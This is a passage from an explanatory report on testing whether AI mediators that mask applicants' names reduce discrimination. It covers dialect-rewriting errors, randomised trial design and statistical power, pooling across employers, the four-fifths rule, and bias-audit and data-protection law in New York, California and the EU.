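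Rewriting dialect can change its meaning. In African-American English, "she been married", with the stress on "been", means that she married long ago and still is. A mediator that rewrites this as "she was married before" wrongly suggests that the marriage has ended, which could matter a great deal in a witness statement. Only people who know the dialect can check such changes reliably.

To measure the damage, the employer can list the facts that matter for each job, such as qualifications and years of experience, and count how many remain in each group's files after masking. It should separately count cases where masking removes a required licence, because that can mean automatic rejection, while losing a hobby has little effect, and an average may hide the difference. An automatic limit on how much text may change won't prevent such serious errors, because deleting a three-letter word like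 "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

The employer should also run the same CV through the mediator under different names, several times per name, to separate the name's effect from the model's ordinary variation between runs.

### Randomising real cases

The earlier steps show whether masking could work, but finding out whether it does takes a trial on real decisions. The employer randomly assigns cases to masked or unmasked review and measures the gap in each, which is minority applicants' success rate minus everyone else's. The gap with masking minus the gap without it is the interaction of group and masking. If it is positive, masking improved minority applicants' chances relative to everyone else's. The Gothenburg study used the same subtraction, but without random assignment, its two sets of jobs may have differed to begin with.

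An employer should randomise by vacancy, masking all the applications for a job or none of them, as the French trial did. Applicants for the same job compete with each other, and a recruiter who saw names on some applications and numbers on others might be suspicious of the numbered ones. Prosecutors can randomise individual cases, because suspects don't compete to avoid being charged.

If masking also adds a second review, the trial needs a third arm in which people decide twice with full information both times. This would separate the effect of the mask from the effect of the extra review. In California, for example, prosecutors have to decide twice and explain any change of mind, which could make them more careful even if the first report were unredacted.

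### How many applicants a trial needs

Suppose an employer has 2,000 applicants, half of them from a minority, and masks half of each group. That gives four cells of 500. If about 10% of applicants get an interview, the standard error of the effect is

√(4 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 500) ≈ 0.027

or 2.7 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of finding an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the true effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error, which is 7.5 points.

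That is a very large effect when only 10% of applicants are interviewed. A 7.5-point gap would mean that 13.75% of majority applicants and 6.25% of minority applicants got interviews, and masking would have to remove all of it. If the rates were 12% and 8%, a mask that closed the gap completely would produce a significant result only about a third of the time.

| Trial, with a 10% interview rate | Standard error, points | Smallest effect with 80% power, points |
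|---|---|---|
| 2,000 applicants, half from the minority | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 2,000 applicants, a fifth from the minority | 3.4 | 9.4 |
| 7,100 applicants, half from the minority | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 28,300 applicants, half from the minority | 0.7 | 2.0 |

The estimate is imprecise because it combines four uncertain rates. With the same 2,000 applicants, the standard error for masking's effect on the overall interview rate would be half as large. An employer could therefore learn fairly precisely how much masking changed the number of interviews but learn little about how it changed who got them.

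These figures also assume that the gap between the groups is the same for every vacancy. If the 2,000 people apply for 50 vacancies and the true gap varies between vacancies with a standard deviation of 5 points, the smallest detectable effect rises from 7.5 to about 8.5 points.

An estimate of zero from the first trial in the table would have a 95% interval of about 5 points on either side. This would not prove that masking made no difference, or that it was harmless.

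### Pooling, and what a small employer can learn

Ten employers that each ran the 2,000-applicant trial could together detect an effect of about 2.4 points. They should estimate the effect within each organisation and then average the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The usual weight is 1 divided by the square of the estimate's standard error.

Pooling applicants from different employers can make masking seem to reduce a gap when it has no effect. Suppose two employers have 2,000 applicants each and masking changes nothing at either. The first has no gap between groups and masks 90% of its applications, while the second has a gap of 8 points and masks half. In the combined data, the gap is 6.7 points without masking and 2.9 points with it, because most of the masked applications come from the employer with no gap. This is a risk for trials like the one in California,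 where Chohlas-Wood and colleagues let offices choose different shares of cases to mask.

A pooled average can also hide opposite effects. If masking helps minority applicants at five firms and hurts them at five others, the average may be near zero. The employers should use the first step of the plan to group firms by how their recruiters treat names and publish each firm's estimate alongside the average.

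An employer with 400 applicants a year can't run a useful trial alone, because it could detect only an effect of about 17 points or more. It would do better to have recruiters reread 400 old applications. One recruiter reads each application with the name and another reads it without, and they swap roles for half of the files. If the two readings lead to different decisions in 10% of cases, and half of the applicants come from the minority, this test can detect an effect of about 9 points or more. That is still a large effect, and recruiters may behave differently than in real hiring because rereading old files has no consequences for them.

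Small employers can still carry out the first four steps in full. These steps can show whether a mediator leaves names in files, garbles foreign qualifications or removes help that recruiters were giving. A larger firm's trial is a reasonable guide to what masking will do at a small firm if recruiters at both firms treat names in much the same way.

### After the names come back

Hiring trials should continue until the job offer, but offers are harder to study because they are rarer than interviews. If 2% of applicants get an offer, the smallest effect that the trial with 2,000 people can detect is about 3.5 points. The largest possible gap between two groups of equal size at that rate is 4 points. Most single employers will therefore learn nothing definite about offers, and they should say so when they report on interviews.

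A log of changed decisions gives earlier warning. The Cologne firm would record whom the recruiter wants to invite before it reveals the names, and then record each invitation it withdraws and the reason. If it withdrew 9 of 100 invitations to minority applicants and 3 of 100 to others, chance could explain the difference, but somebody should read the nine reasons.

Keeping the log can change the decisions it records. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues planned to check whether prosecutors adjust their first decision to make a later reversal less likely. A recruiter could do the same by inviting fewer borderline candidates. The trial should therefore compare total interviews in the two arms as well as the gap between groups.

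An employer can judge the quality of its decisions by comparing how many new employees per vacancy are still there and doing well after a year. Managers' ratings may reflect the bias that masking was supposed to avoid, so sales, error rates or staff turnover are better measures where they exist. A prosecutor's office could count how many charges later fail in court.

Masking can affect people it wasn't designed for. German public employers, for example, must generally interview severely disabled applicants unless they are plainly unqualified. If a mediator deleted every mention of disability, the recruiter couldn't comply, so someone else on staff would have to see that information. A mask for ethnicity may also remove dates and places that reveal age or social class, which could help or hurt older and poorer applicants.

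Checking many groups raises the chance of a false alarm. Ten independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result even if masking affects nobody. The employer should name two or three groups in advance and treat an unexpected result in any other group as a reason to run another test.

### The four-fifths rule

Many employers will want a simpler test. The best-known one comes from guidelines that American federal agencies issued in 1978. A selection-rate ratio below four fifths (0.80) generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, which means that a practice puts a group at a disadvantage, whatever the employer intended. A presidential order in 2025 directed federal agencies to give adverse-impact cases low priority, but it didn't remove applicants' right to sue.

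The ratio describes outcomes at one moment, so it can't show the mask's effect. In the table, majority applicants have a 10% chance of an interview throughout.

| | Minority rate before masking | Ratio before | Minority rate after masking | Ratio after | Four-fifths rule after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask does nothing | 9.0% | 0.90 | 9.0% | 0.90 | Pass |
| Mask does harm | 9.0% | 0.90 | 8.2% | 0.82 | Pass |
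| Mask helps | 5.0% | 0.50 | 7.5% | 0.75 | Fail |

The only mask that helped fails in the last column, so an employer that looked only at that column would drop it and keep the harmful mask.

Passing doesn't rule out discrimination either. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, the contact rate for Black names was 0.92 times the rate for White names, a comfortable pass, even though the names were the only systematic difference between the applications.

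The ratio is unreliable when there are few applicants. If an employer treats two groups of 100 applicants alike and interviews about 10% of them, the ratio will fall below 0.80 more than half the time by chance. With 500 in each group, it still will nearly a quarter of the time. An employer that reports the ratio should also report the number of applicants and a confidence interval.

### What the law requires

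New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest thing to a legal duty to test. According to Akin Gump's *Postponement of NYC Law Regulating Use of AI in Employment Decisions* (2023), it forbids employers to use an automated employment decision tool unless the tool has had a bias audit in the past year, and the city was due to start enforcing it in July 2023. The audit calculates selection-rate ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary, but the law doesn't set a threshold for passing.

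The law probably doesn't cover a mediator that only deletes names. Charter Data Privacy's *NYC LL 144 (AEDT)* summarises a covered tool as one that issues a "simplified output" that substantially assists an employment decision. The city's rules give scores, rankings and recommendations as examples, and exclude tools that only translate or transcribe text. A mediator that also scores applicants could fall under the law, but the audit would examine the scores, not whether hiding names had helped anyone.

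The state comptroller called enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city's review of employers' bias audits was inadequate and that the city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

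California's employment rules give employers a reason to carry out a bias audit, though they do not require one. Under state Civil Rights Council regulations that took effect in October 2025, evidence in a discrimination case can include whether the employer tested for bias, how good the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. Employers must also keep data from automated decision systems for four years. The regulations define these systems to include software that helps a human make an employment decision, so the definition is broader than New York's and may well cover a masking mediator.

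The European Union's AI Act classes systems for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030.

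A masking mediator may or may not count as high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines classify tools that score or rank candidates as high-risk, but exempt a tool that only organises the information in CVs into a searchable database, because that is a narrow procedural task. Deleting names looks more like organising CVs than scoring candidates. But McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* sums up the test as whether a system materially influences a decision about someone's career, and a mask that works does change who gets an interview. The case for exempting a mediator that writes summaries or recommends people is much weaker.

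If the mediator is high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer, as its deployer, to monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, tell applicants that they are subject to it and assign competent people to oversee it. The employer must also suspend the mediator if there is reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, including to fundamental rights. The provider has the heavier duty of checking the system's data for bias, and an employer that builds its own mediator becomes the provider.

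None of these laws requires an employer to show that masking reduces discrimination, and the rules on race-blind charging don't require prosecutors to show it either. California's regulators told prosecutors to confirm that their software is accurate on representative documents and stays accurate, which matches the second step of the plan.

### Keeping group data away from the judge

An employer can't measure a gap between groups without knowing which group each applicant belongs to, so it has to keep the information it hides from its recruiters, but store it separately from the applications. For example, when Elif Kaya applies, she fills in a voluntary form about her gender and background, which goes to someone with no part in hiring. That person stores it under "Candidate 114" and matches it with the recruiter's decisions only after the recruiter has made them.

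The firm should ask for this information before it decides which vacancies to mask, so that masking can't affect who answers. Some applicants will decline, and if they differ from those who answer, the result may not hold for everyone. The comparison between masked and unmasked vacancies will still be fair for those who answered.

Guessing people's backgrounds from their names, as Airbnb does, avoids the need for a form but introduces errors. If the groups are equal in size and the guess is wrong for 10% of each, every measured gap shrinks to 80% of its true size, and so does the measured effect of the mask. The trial then needs over 50% more applicants to detect that effect.

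European data-protection law generally bars organisations from processing special categories of data, which include ethnic origin but not gender. The 2026 regulation added an exception, Article 4a, which allows but does not require deployers to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data-protection authorities had recommended clear limits and robust safeguards for such processing.

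Under these conditions, an employer may use real data on ethnicity only if synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't work, and it must record why. Invented CVs are enough for much of the first four steps, so the case for real data is strongest in the trial. It is unclear whether the exception, which concerns AI systems, covers a study of how human recruiters treat unmasked applicants. The employer should get legal advice on that before it starts.

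Article 4a also forbids passing the sensitive data to other parties, which seems to rule out pooling applicants' records across employers. The firms can instead share only their estimates and standard errors, which are enough to calculate the weighted average. Very small groups still need care, because a table showing that the only Turkish applicant for a post was rejected identifies that person.

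The employer must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The mediator's logs may have to be kept longer, so the data and the logs belong in separate files. A company that hires in both the EU and California will probably need a different schedule for each, because California requires records to be kept for four years.
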